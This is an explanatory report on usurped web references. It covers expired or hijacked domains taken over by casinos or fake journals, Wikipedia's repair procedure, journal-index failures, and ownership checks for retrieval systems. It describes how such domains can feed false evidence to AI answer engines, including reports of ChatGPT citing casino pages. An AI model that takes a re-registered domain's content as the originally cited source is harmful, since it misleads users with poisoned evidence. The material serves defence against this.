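When an editor adds a reference to an encyclopedia or a journal index, readers assume that somebody looked at the source and found it good enough to cite. If the source's website goes offline, readers get an error and know that they cannot check it. If somebody else takes over the domain, the link works again, and readers may still assume that somebody checked what it now shows. A usurped reference is therefore worse than a dead one, because it can supply false evidence for a claim instead of just leaving the claim without evidence.

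Link-repair software can also miss the change, because it often looks only for errors. *Internet Archive Wayback Machine Link Fixer* describes a WordPress plugin that checks each link once a week. After three errors in a row, the plugin treats the link as broken and can replace it with a copy from the Wayback Machine, "unless the target website comes back". The plugin's makers say Wikipedia has a similar policy.

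How well this rule works depends on how the domain changed hands. A name that goes through redemption and pending deletion is offline for at least 35 days, long enough for weekly checks to record about five errors. A name that a registrar auctions before deletion may be offline for little more than a week, which is too short for them to record three. Even after the plugin has switched to the archived copy, a check that looks only for errors could treat the new owner's site as the old one coming back.

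### Wikipedia's decision tree

Wikipedia has a separate procedure for usurped references. An editor works through it in this order:

1. If an archive holds a copy of the original page, keep the citation, link it to the copy and mark the original address as usurped.
2. If there is no copy but readers could check the source without the address, delete the address and keep the rest of the citation.
3. If neither applies, delete the whole citation.

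Suppose an article about a footballer cites a newspaper report, a scanned club yearbook and a fan's website, and casinos now own all three domains. The Wayback Machine has the newspaper report, so the editor links to that copy. No archive saved the scan, but libraries hold the printed yearbook, so the editor keeps the citation and removes only the web address. No copy of the fan's page survives, so the editor deletes that citation, and the sentence it supported needs another source.

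Wikipedia's editors and bots tag dead links but leave the address in place, because somebody may find a copy of the page later. In 2025 about 300,000 articles had these tags, according to Wikipedia's URL change requests, the page where editors ask for repairs to whole websites at once. Every few years, an editor called GreenC searches for the missing copies with a bot, WaybackMedic, which typically finds about 15% of them. If the domain of a remaining dead link has lapsed, anyone who registers it can turn the link into a usurped reference.

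Many dead pages have no archived copy because nobody saved them in time. Researchers found in 2022 that for almost half of the links Wikipedia had marked as permanently dead, the Internet Archive first tried to save the page months or years after an editor had cited it. By then the link no longer worked.

Wikipedia editors mark usurped addresses in two ways. The standard citation forms have a setting that hides the original address from readers, according to *Template:Citation Style documentation/url*, Climate Change AI's copy of Wikipedia's instructions. For references outside those forms, editors wrap the archive link in a template called "usurped", which stops automated tools from converting the reference to a standard form and accidentally reactivating the old address. About 8,200 pages use the template. This excludes references marked through the setting, and there appears to be no published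 total for both.

The first step of the procedure also relies on an archive that hasn't altered its copies. In February 2026, English Wikipedia decided to remove all of its roughly 695,000 links to Archive.today. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Blacklists Archive.today, Starts Removing 695,000 Archive Links* reports that editors had caught the service altering saved pages to insert a blogger's name, apparently because of a grudge. The ban also covers related domains such as archive.is and archive.ph, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*. If Archive.today held the only copy of a usurped page, the editor now has to go to the second or third step.

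Expired domains can also affect saved pages. A saved page may still load a script or another file from the live web. If the domain that supplied the file has expired, its new owner can change what the saved page shows. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) describe research from 2017 that found isolated cases of this on the Internet Archive.

### empoweringindia.org and the titles of its references

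On 3 November 2024, a Wikipedia editor reported in Wikipedia's *Link rot/URL change requests/Archives/2024/November* (2024) that empoweringindia.org now belonged to a gambling website. The domain appeared on 655 pages, and Citation bot, a program that fills in and corrects references, had changed the titles of links to the domain. The editor did not give the new titles, but they presumably came from the gambling site, since such tools read titles from the linked page. The editor wrote that somebody had sold the domain, so it may never have expired.

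Replacing the titles put gambling text in the references, where it could reach anyone who read the article, including an AI system that never opened a link. It also removed information that could help with repairs. When CityNews, a Canadian news site, changed its addresses, GreenC's bot rebuilt many of them from the titles in the citations. In another repair, the bot fixed references to a sports hall of fame on 85 pages but failed on 18 others, at least two of them because somebody had slightly altered the titles.

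A tool called reFill caused a smaller problem of the same kind. It copied sale notices from HugeDomains, a domain name reseller, into references on about 20 pages. GreenC did not think this was malicious, because reFill adds whatever title it finds.

GreenC repaired empoweringindia.org together with other domains that gambling sites had taken over, in the 19th batch of a project called JUDI. (*Judi* is Indonesian for gambling.)

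| Domain in batch 19 | Pages affected | Reported in 2024 | Time until repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| singapore-elections.com | not given | 26 September | 40 days |
| ittiofauna.org, with photos of European fish | about 18 | 27 September | 39 days |
| empoweringindia.org | 655 | 3 November | 2 days |
| michmarkers.com | 262 | 3 November | 2 days |

All four repairs finished at the same time on the afternoon of 5 November, so the wait depended mainly on how soon the next batch ran. These delays leave out the time between the takeover and the report. A casino may have owned a domain for months before an editor clicked on a link to it.

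GreenC's software catches some pages that load normally after their content has gone. While repairing old links to the *Philadelphia Inquirer*'s site, philly.com, it found 2,032 that led to the home page instead of the article. But it could not handle a set of links to the Chinese platform Weibo, because GreenC did not know how to detect error pages in a foreign script. A gambling page in Thai could be similarly hard to detect.

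Sometimes the former owner has a new address, and editors can link to that instead of an archived copy. The sports hall of fame had moved to another domain, so GreenC had to write code that removed the "usurped" marks and inserted the new links. GreenC had never done this before but expected more such cases.

### Academic journals whose domains lapsed

A hijacked journal is a fake that copies a legitimate journal's title, ISSN (the number that identifies a periodical) and other details. Its operators charge authors for publication and skip peer review. If the real journal's domain expires, they can take over its web address too.

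Anna Abalkina described three such cases in *Three journals’ web domains expired. Then major indexes pointed to hijacked versions*, written for the news site Retraction Watch in May 2023. She researches academic fraud at Freie Universität Berlin and co-founded the site's list of hijacked journals.

| Journal | Takeover of the domain | Index that pointed to the fake |
|---|---|---|
| *Russian Law Journal* | Expired at the end of 2022; fake site online by January 2023 | Clarivate's Master Journal List |
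| *Journal of Academic Leadership* | On sale for $3,000 in December 2021; sold by March 2022 | Scopus, which later removed the link |
| *Lampyrid* | Expired; a researcher identified the fake in May 2023 | Clarivate's Master Journal List |

These links are especially harmful because authors use the indexes to check whether a journal is genuine. Fake *Russian Law Journal* content also got into Web of Science, Clarivate's database of research papers. The real journal had stopped publishing in 2021, so Abalkina concluded that all 59 papers indexed for 2022 and 2023 may have come from the hijackers.

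The word "potentially" matters because the fake site appeared only around the start of 2023. Any papers that entered the database during 2022 arrived before the known takeover, but if 2022 is only the date printed on them, the hijackers could have backdated them. *Journal hijacking* (Abalkina, 2025) reports that hundreds of accepted papers later entered Web of Science, but its source for this is the 2023 article, which documents 59. The fake was still online at the journal's old address in 2025. Neither article reports whether Clarivate removed the papers.

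Elsevier, which runs the rival index Scopus, went further and deleted the homepage links of every journal in the index in December 2023. Abalkina (2024), in *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus*, had identified 67 hijacked journals that got into Scopus from 2013 onwards. The hijackers had compromised only the homepage link in 23 cases, had only got papers indexed in 33, and had done both in 11. Elsevier had removed 13 of the false links before the wider deletion, according to The Publication Plan's *Hijacked journals* (2024).

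Deleting the links could fully solve only the 23 cases where the homepage link was the only problem. The other 44 involved papers, which stay in the database after a homepage link is deleted. Hijackers were still getting into Scopus in 2024, according to one of the posts collected with Retraction Watch's *Scopus indexed a journal with a fake editorial board*. According to Abalkina's conference slides, Scopus deletes hijacked papers without documenting the removal, so Abalkina wants the index to be more open about it. Without a public record, someone who cited one of those papers may never find out that it was removed.

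Retraction Watch's list, which now has 400 entries, still includes hijackers' sites that have gone offline. Abalkina told Retraction Watch that this record can help explain bad citations later.

A journal that is still publishing can also lose control of an old domain. *Linguistica Antverpiensia* had adopted a longer title and a new domain, and in 2021 hijackers re-registered the old domain and revived the shorter title. Scopus was still indexing the hijacked version after it was discovered.

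With the homepage links gone, Thomas Jefferson University's *Scopus Addresses Hijacked Journal Sites* tells readers to reach a journal through the "view at publisher" link on an individual article. Those links use a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code whose web destination the publisher can update after moving to a new domain. This makes a DOI safer than an ordinary address, but it doesn't prove that a journal is genuine. Abalkina warns that fraudulent publishers sometimes register real DOIs for hijacked journals. The DOI system also depends on its own domain, doi.org, which briefly lapsed in January 2015, according to a reader's comment under the 2023 article.

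### Groklaw

Groklaw was a website that explained the long legal fight between the software company SCO and IBM over the Linux operating system. It stopped publishing articles around 2013 but stayed online as an archive. In August 2025, visitors found its masthead above a guide to cryptocurrency casinos.

Nobody has established that Groklaw's domain expired. FOSS Force's *Groklaw Domain Hijacked* considers both a hack and an expired registration possible. According to the registration record, the domain was created on 3 October 2003 and is registered until 3 October 2027. A name that had been deleted and re-registered would have a newer creation date, so dropcatching is very unlikely. An auction before deletion, a private sale and a hack would all fit the record.

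An editor who cited Groklaw can repair the citation without knowing what happened to the site. Wikipedia's procedure applies when an address has come to serve spam or advertising, and the editor can link to an archived copy from before August 2025. The cause matters more to the site's rightful owner, who could clean up after a hack but might have to buy the domain back after an auction.

### Whether AI assistants follow these references

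There appears to be no documented case of an AI assistant opening a Wikipedia reference, landing on a re-registered domain and repeating what it found, but each step is possible. Chen, Canini and colleagues observed AI search services fetching pages from their test sites, and Citation bot's changes show that software can mistake a new owner's page for the cited source. Digitaloft's investigation found ChatGPT citing casino pages, but the investigator could not see how ChatGPT had found them, so we can't tell whether it followed a Wikipedia reference.

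How often assistants follow references is also unknown. They probably open footnotes more often when verifying a claim or finding its original source than when only summarising an encyclopedia article, so fact-checking tools may be more exposed than ordinary chatbots.

Wikipedia's repairs protect an assistant that reads the displayed article, but they may not protect a program that reads the underlying code. Citation forms must still contain the original address even when they hide it, and Wayback Machine links normally end with it. A program that collects every web address in the code could therefore send an assistant to a casino site from a reference that an editor has already fixed. Builders can avoid this by discarding any address marked as usurped and keeping the archive link whole. Copies of Wikipedia made before the repair need a separate check, because they lack the mark and often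 the archive link.

Papers from hijacked journals can reach an assistant even if it never visits the hijacked domain. The World Health Organization's library of COVID-19 research took its papers from databases such as Scopus and Web of Science. Retraction Watch reported that Abalkina found hundreds of papers from hijacked journals among the library's more than 318,000. Not all of those journals had lost a domain, and a paper without peer review can still be accurate. But a research assistant that searches such a library would find these papers alongside properly reviewed ones, and the web address would not show which were which.

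### Before an owner lets a domain go

An owner can prevent all of this by continuing to pay for the domain. UNU puts the cost at $10 to $15 a year for an ordinary name. The usual way to recover a generic domain without going to court is a complaint under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), which typically costs $1,500 to $2,000, at least 100 times the annual fee.

The complaint may also fail. The former owner has to prove that the domain is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the new holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and is using it in bad faith. A finished research project may never have had a trademark. The new holder can also argue that the name was free for anyone to register.

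Organisations with hundreds of old names may not want to keep them all. UNU recommends keeping former main domains that were in use for five years or more, names close to a current trademark, and addresses that still attract many direct visitors or appear in print. It says organisations can consider releasing campaign addresses with a clear end date. That advice fits poorly with UNU's own example, a project site that a stranger restored after the project ended. The end of a campaign doesn't remove other people's links to its site, so an owner should count those links before deciding whether to release the address.

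To make that decision, the owner needs a list of every domain it holds. UNU advises reviewing the list once a year and setting reminders 90 days before each expiry date. The list should also name at least two people who can log in to the registrar account. Abalkina knows of journals that lost their domains because they could not regain access, and recommends planning for when the person who holds the password leaves.

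An owner who decides to release a name should first deal with the references to it, while the original site is still online:

- Save every page in a public archive, so that Wikipedia's editors have a copy to link to.
- Replace links to the domain on the organisation's other websites and in documents it still distributes.
- Ask Wikipedia's editors to change the references in bulk, and give them the new address of each page if there is one.
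- Tell journal indexes and other directories that list the domain as an official homepage.

UNU also recommends redirecting the old domain to the current site for 12 to 24 months before release, so that visitors and search engines learn the new address. But people who click an old link then arrive at the right page and have no reason to tell the citing website that its link is out of date. A page that announces the closing date and gives the new address would be less convenient, but it would prompt more websites to update their links.

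Some references will remain because nobody maintains the pages they are on. The owner can find many of them by checking which websites still send visitors to the old domain. If those include encyclopedias, government reports or medical advice, renewing the domain for another year is safer than releasing it.

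## Detecting a change of owner before a page is used as evidence

Former owners and encyclopedia editors will never deal with every old link, so a retrieval system has to check some domains itself. The check must establish whether a domain still has the owner it had when other people decided to trust it. The domain's age doesn't show this, because an old name can have a new owner.

### A check in four steps

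The check starts from the date of the link used as a reason to trust the page. For a Wikipedia reference, the article's edit history shows when an editor added it. The date to use is usually the publication date for a newspaper's link and the approval date for a company's list of approved sources. If nobody recorded the date, the earliest snapshot of the linking page that includes the link at least shows that the link existed by then.

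1. Compare the link's date with the domain's creation date, which software can look up through RDAP. If the domain's creation date is later, the registration that existed when somebody made the link has ended. An earlier creation date settles nothing, because an auctioned name keeps its old date.
2. Look for a gap in the domain's history. Some companies and researchers keep daily records of which names are active in the domain name system (DNS). An absence of about a month fits redemption and deletion.
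3. Compare the live page with a snapshot from around the link's date. The publisher's name, authors and contact details matter as much as the subject, since a new owner may continue with the old subject.
4. Decide whether to use the live page, discount it or replace it with the snapshot.

| What the checks find | What the system does |
|---|---|
| No sign of a new owner, and the page still matches the snapshot | Uses the live page |
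| A new owner, and a snapshot of the page the link referred to | Uses the snapshot and gives its date in the answer |
| A new owner and no snapshot | Ignores links older than the takeover and treats the site as new and unknown |
| Too little data to tell | Looks for a second source that doesn't depend on this domain |

Discounting a page after its domain changes owner is milder than blocking it. The new page may be accurate, but it should get no credit from links people made to the previous owner's site. A search company can ignore those links when it ranks pages. A developer who buys search results receives them already ranked, but can still require another source for any claim the page supports.

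### A worked example

Suppose the Fellmoor Trust, an invented charity, tests the water in local springs and publishes the results at fellmoor.example. (Nobody can register a name under .example, but suppose it follows the timetable for generic endings.)

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2012 | The trust registers the domain |
| 14 May 2019 | An encyclopedia editor cites the trust's page on one spring, which reports too much arsenic |
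| 2 June 2019 | A web archive saves the page |
| 3 March 2023 | The registration expires |
| 12 April 2023 | The registrar deletes the name, which disappears from DNS |
| 17 May 2023 | The registry releases the name, and a seller of bottled water registers it |
| 9 November 2024 | A local newspaper links to the seller's shop |
| 5 October 2026 | A user asks an assistant whether the spring water is safe to drink |

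The assistant follows the encyclopedia's reference and finds a page that recommends the water. The domain's creation date is 17 May 2023, four years after the editor added the link. DNS records show that the domain was absent for 35 days before that date. The June 2019 snapshot has the trust's name and laboratory results, but the live page has neither.

The system should therefore use the snapshot. It can report that the trust found too much arsenic in 2019, but it needs a recent source to say whether the water is safe now. The newspaper linked to the site after the takeover, so the link counts in the seller's favour, but a link to a shop is poor evidence about arsenic.

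A simpler rule that rejects domains less than a year old would have accepted the seller's page, because the new registration was more than three years old when the user asked.

If the registrar had auctioned the name and the seller had received it on 15 April 2023, the creation date would still be 3 March 2012, and the site might have been offline for little more than a week. Only the snapshot would reveal the change. If the seller had also restored the trust's old page and changed "unsafe" to "safe", even the subject and the publisher's name would match. The system would then have to compare the exact text, for example with a stored content hash.

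### Missing and misleading registration data

A domain won in an expired-domain auction keeps its original creation date, according to *If I win a domain in the Expired Auction*, a help page from the registrar Dynadot. Most registration records also hide the owner's name, so in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026) judge it impractical to detect such sales through RDAP, the protocol for looking up those records.

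The data has further gaps for country endings. Records for Germany's .de omit the creation date, and Estonia's .ee has no RDAP server. The daily files of active names come mainly from generic endings, so for many country domains a system has to rely on snapshots and any DNS lookups it has recorded itself.

Thottungal Valapu and colleagues combine these incomplete sources to estimate when each registration of a domain began and ended. Their program works in four phases:

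1. It marks every day on which the domain appeared in DNS.
2. It joins consecutive days into periods.
3. It adds the RDAP evidence. A creation date in the middle of a period splits the period in two, because somebody must have registered the name again.
4. It merges neighbouring periods if the gap between them is shorter than 80 days and RDAP provides no reason to keep them apart.

The researchers chose a cautious 80-day threshold because they would rather miss a re-registration than report one that never happened. That threshold would miss the 35-day gap in the Fellmoor example, so only the creation date would reveal that takeover. A retrieval system can use a shorter threshold, perhaps 30 days, if a gap only triggers a snapshot comparison and not a verdict. The researchers had not yet measured their program's accuracy and were still trying to obtain true registration histories from a large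 registry.

The creation date can also wrongly suggest a new owner if the original owner loses a domain by accident and registers it again. The snapshots from before and after the gap should then match, so the system can keep using the page.

### How often to repeat the check

Thottungal Valapu and colleagues developed this method to study other systems that depend on domain ownership. These systems check that somebody controls a domain, then link the domain to something else, such as a cryptocurrency wallet or the right to publish software. If the link outlasts the ownership, the researchers call it a zombie.

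| System | When it checks ownership | Share of links that were outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Name Service, older method (cryptocurrency wallets) | Once | 24% |
| Maven Central (Java software components) | Once | 15% |
| Security certificates for new websites | Again when the certificate expires, often after 90 days | 2.7% |
| Ethereum Name Service, newer method | At every use | None, by design |

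The percentages don't isolate the effect of the checking schedule. The certificates belonged to domains registered within a six-month period, too short for an ordinary one-year registration to expire, whereas the software links had accumulated over about 20 years. The design of the systems still supports the same conclusion, because a system that never checks again cannot detect a new owner.

A company that approves a list of sources once and never revisits it has the same weakness. It could store each domain's creation date with the approval and check it again whenever an assistant opens a page on that domain. If the date has changed, the system can suspend the approval until somebody compares the snapshots. This takes one lookup and doesn't require the date of any link, but it still misses auctioned domains.

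If checking at every use is too slow, the company can time its checks around the domain's expiry date. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that domains in the two systems that check only once mostly lapsed just after an anniversary of their registration. According to WIPO's *Q&A*, a guide to expired names from the UN agency for intellectual property, the registration record also shows whether a name is in its renewal period, in redemption or pending deletion. When one of these statuses appears, the company can save the approved page, if it is still online, and check the domain more often until the owner renews it or someone else takes it over.

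### Blocking recently registered domains

Some software sets a minimum age for domains. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) describes a link integrity management system (LiMS) that protects a website's visitors from outside files and links that have changed. A small program in the visitor's browser intercepts each request and checks with the website's server whether to allow it. The server applies policies chosen by the site's administrator, one of which blocks any domain registered too recently unless the administrator has listed it as an exception.

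To see whether such a rule would be practical for websites, So and colleagues looked at the links on 85 home pages in ten web snapshots taken over about a year. In that time, 45 of the pages never added a link to a domain newer than the newest one they already linked to. The other 40 did so at least once. For example, a company in the Dominican Republic linked to a related domain 14 days after its registration, so its administrator would have needed an exception. The blog kottke.org constantly linked to new sites and had no stable pattern.

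An answer engine has to read new websites, and by Infoblox's count, four out of five newly registered domains have no earlier owner. A minimum domain age would temporarily exclude the honest sites among them, and it would still admit a re-registered domain once it had been registered long enough. The rule suits a short list of approved sources much better than the open web.

LiMS added 250 to 400 milliseconds to the first load of a page, depending on the connection, and almost nothing to later visits, because it stores its decisions. If the browser cannot reach the LiMS server after several attempts, the protection switches off so that the website keeps working. A retrieval system whose registration lookup fails would do better to treat the domain as unchecked and look for a second source.

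### EchoLoc

A change of owner doesn't show what the new owner is doing with the domain. Researchers from Infoblox and Stony Brook University built EchoLoc, which Muzammil and colleagues presented in February 2026, to automatically find malicious websites on re-registered domains. They ran it for 32 days in July and August 2025.

EchoLoc starts with a feed of registration records. When a domain appears as newly registered, the software searches older records for the same name with an earlier creation date and counts a match as a re-registration. It found 1.5 million re-registrations, or about 46,600 a day.

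To save work, EchoLoc examines a domain only if Infoblox's customers, all of them companies or other organisations, look it up after it is re-registered. They looked up about 66,000 of the re-registered domains. Infoblox's existing security data covered 43,000 of these, which left 23,000 for EchoLoc to assess.

EchoLoc then tries to save a screenshot and the underlying code of each site, which worked for 88% of the domains. It uses CLIP to turn each screenshot into a list of numbers and groups sites whose numbers are similar. It evaluates one randomly chosen site from each group and applies the verdict to the whole group. This cut the work by 55%, but one wrong verdict can affect many sites. One of the largest groups consisted mainly of news sites, where an accurate page and an invented one can look alike.

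For each site that needs its own evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the screenshot and the code. It returns a threat score from 0 to 10, a confidence score, a one-word category and a short explanation. These go into a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The classifier also uses the screenshot's code and 15 page features, such as hidden scripts and words like "casino". The researchers trained it on some of the 2,000 re-registered domains that a security professional had labelled by hand.

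The test results show why the language model was combined with other evidence. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of malicious sites that the classifier catches.

| Evidence available to the classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Page code and screenshot | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o's assessment | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 |

GPT-4o's assessment alone led to too many false alarms, while the page features alone missed one malicious site in six.

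Of the domains looked up, 9,171 (13.9%) were malicious. Infoblox's existing data accounted for 5,330 of them, so EchoLoc's classifier contributed the other 3,841. GPT-4o had classed 3,039 of those as gambling, 312 as adult content and 308 as scams. They included a local golf club's former website, first registered in 1998, which now promoted a slot-machine app, and a scientific conference's former website, whose domain dated only from 2023.

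More than 210,000 of the 1.5 million domains had been re-registered at least twice, and one had been re-registered 21 times. A system that finds an old snapshot therefore has to make sure it dates from when the publisher the link referred to owned the domain, because the owner just before the current one may have been someone else.

### The count of 144.6 million registrations

Muzammil and colleagues report that EchoLoc analysed 144.6 million new registrations in 32 days. That cannot be right if "new registration" has its usual meaning. The consulting firm Interisle counted nearly 85 million new domains under generic endings in all of 2025 (*Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market*, 2026). Country endings could hardly account for the difference, because generic endings make up 63% of all domains.

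Three other figures point to a much lower number:

- Interisle cites Infoblox's own count of 100.8 million newly observed domains in 2025, including country endings. That is about 8.8 million in 32 days.
- Infoblox reported about 65,000 re-registrations a day in the first half of 2026, roughly 20% of new names, which implies about 10.4 million new names in 32 days.
- Domain Name Wire's *What percentage of new domain registrations are for malicious purposes* (2026) puts the total at eight to ten million a month.

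EchoLoc's figure is about 14 times the highest of these. The paper also describes the 144.6 million as "total WHOIS registrations", so it may include every record in the feed, even updates to existing domains. If this is a mistake, it doesn't affect the count of 9,171 malicious domains, but it makes re-registration look rare, at 1% of new names. If the true total was about ten million, the share was about 15%, much closer to Infoblox's later figure.

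### Why rare targets produce false alarms

EchoLoc's precision of 0.95 applies to a set of sites in which malicious ones were common, making up 26% of the 2,000 labelled domains. If the test sites had the same mix, 1,000 of them would include 260 malicious sites and 740 harmless ones. With a recall of 0.95, the classifier would catch 247 of the 260 malicious sites. Those 247 would be 95% of its alarms, so it would raise 260 alarms in total, 13 of them false. The false-positive rate would therefore be 13 ÷ 740, or about 1.8%.

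Suppose a retrieval system runs the same classifier on 1,000 sites of which only ten are malicious. It catches nine or ten of them, but also flags about 17 of the 990 harmless sites. Only about a third of its alarms are right, although the classifier is exactly as good as before. In general:

share of alarms that are right = (recall × m) ÷ (recall × m + f × (1 − m))

Here m is the malicious share of the sites checked, and f is the false-positive rate.

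The 1.8% false-positive rate may be slightly too high. Muzammil and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 98.1%, which fits better with a test set that was 19% malicious and a false-positive rate of about 1.2%. The table gives the result for both rates.

| Malicious share of the sites checked | Alarms that are right, if f is 1.8% | Alarms that are right, if f is 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 26%, as in the labelled domains | 95% | 97% |
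| 13.9%, as in the re-registered domains that customers looked up | 90% | 93% |
| 1% | 35% | 45% |
| 0.35%, as in the survey of search results by Zhang, Ye and colleagues | 16% | 22% |

The table supports checking ownership first. If a system runs the classifier on every page it retrieves, most of its alarms will probably be false, but about nine in ten could be right if it checks only domains that have changed hands. This assumes that the error rates stay the same, which is uncertain for sites that differ from those in the test.

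A site can also contain false claims without being malicious. EchoLoc treats categories such as gambling and phishing as high-risk and educational sites as low-risk, so it probably wouldn't flag a neat health guide with one invented dosage.

### Credibility lists and domain age

Security tools can miss false information. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) is a dataset of 2,672 domains known mostly for fake, unreliable or otherwise questionable content. Google Safe Browsing, which warns of malware and deceptive sites, flagged only two of them.

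The CRED-1 dataset includes domain age, which RDAP supplied for 87% of entries. The median age was 14 years, so Loth and colleagues conclude that age is a weak sign of misinformation. Age still adds a little to a domain's credibility score, which runs from 0 to 1. The gain is 0.035 at 14 years and rises to at most 0.05 as the domain approaches 20 years. A domain re-registered after deletion loses this bonus at the dataset's next age update, while an auctioned domain keeps it.

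The category label affects the score much more, and it describes whoever ran the site when it was assessed. If that owner gives up the domain, an honest new owner inherits any bad label. The full version of CRED-1 stores each domain's registration date, so a user of the dataset can look up the current registration date and set the label aside if the two differ.

### An openly disclosed relaunch

The site at addictinginfo.org shows how a new owner can disclose a takeover. Addicting Info's *History of this domain* explains that the domain hosted a progressive political news site from about 2011 until the late 2010s. BuzzFeed News included that site in a 2016 study of hyperpartisan Facebook pages. The news site stopped publishing, the domain's registration lapsed, and the present owner acquired it in 2026.

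The new site publishes explainers on public life, such as how food stamps work. It doesn't use the earlier writers' names or republish their articles, because it can't verify many of the claims in them. A few widely cited old addresses now lead to a short note about the original page. Other old article addresses lead to the topic page that best matches the words in the address.

Those redirects help human visitors, but they could confuse software. A program that follows an old reference may land on a working page about roughly the right subject, written by somebody else years after the reference. The page could even support the sentence that cites it, so checking that the subjects match might not reveal the problem. The history page makes the change of publisher clear, but this helps only if the program reads that page.

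The procedure should treat the old references and the new articles differently. For a reference from 2014, the system should look for a snapshot of the original article, as a Wikipedia editor would, and take into account the earlier site's reputation for partisanship. It should evaluate a new explainer like one on any site founded in 2026, without counting the earlier site's articles for or against it.

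This relaunch would look much like the one at CambridgeAnalytica.org if a checker considered only registration date and subject, because the new owner there also publishes articles close to the domain's old theme. But one site discloses the takeover, while the other used an invented author. Disclosure gives a checker specific statements to compare with the registration record and the archive, though it doesn't prove accuracy, since a dishonest owner could write a similar history page.

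### What answer-engine companies say they check

Google finds breaches of its spam policies with automated systems and, when necessary, human reviewers, according to Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*. The description does not specify whether the automated systems compare a domain's creation date with the dates of links to it, or how they treat auctioned domains.

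TechRadar's *Criminals and scammers are using hacked websites and expired domain names*, a report on the Digitaloft investigation, asserts that ChatGPT can't verify who owns a site the way a search engine can. This is the magazine's judgement, not a statement by OpenAI, and the casino citations alone don't prove it.

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* has a section on reviewing sources and results. A reader who follows a citation can see the domain name and the current page, but would have to look up the domain's registration record and an old snapshot of the site to discover that the owner had changed.

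ChatGPT may also get its search results from more than one source. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change hidden search pipelines* reports that outside analysts found four source labels in ChatGPT's search data. In one analyst's dataset, a source labelled "Labrador" was the main one for 88.1% of prompts, but the main source changed for 11.6% of prompts when the analyst repeated them. If only some of these sources filter out re-registered domains, the same question could bring up a casino on a charity's old domain one day and not the next. An auditor should repeat each question and, where the data show it, record which source supplied the page.
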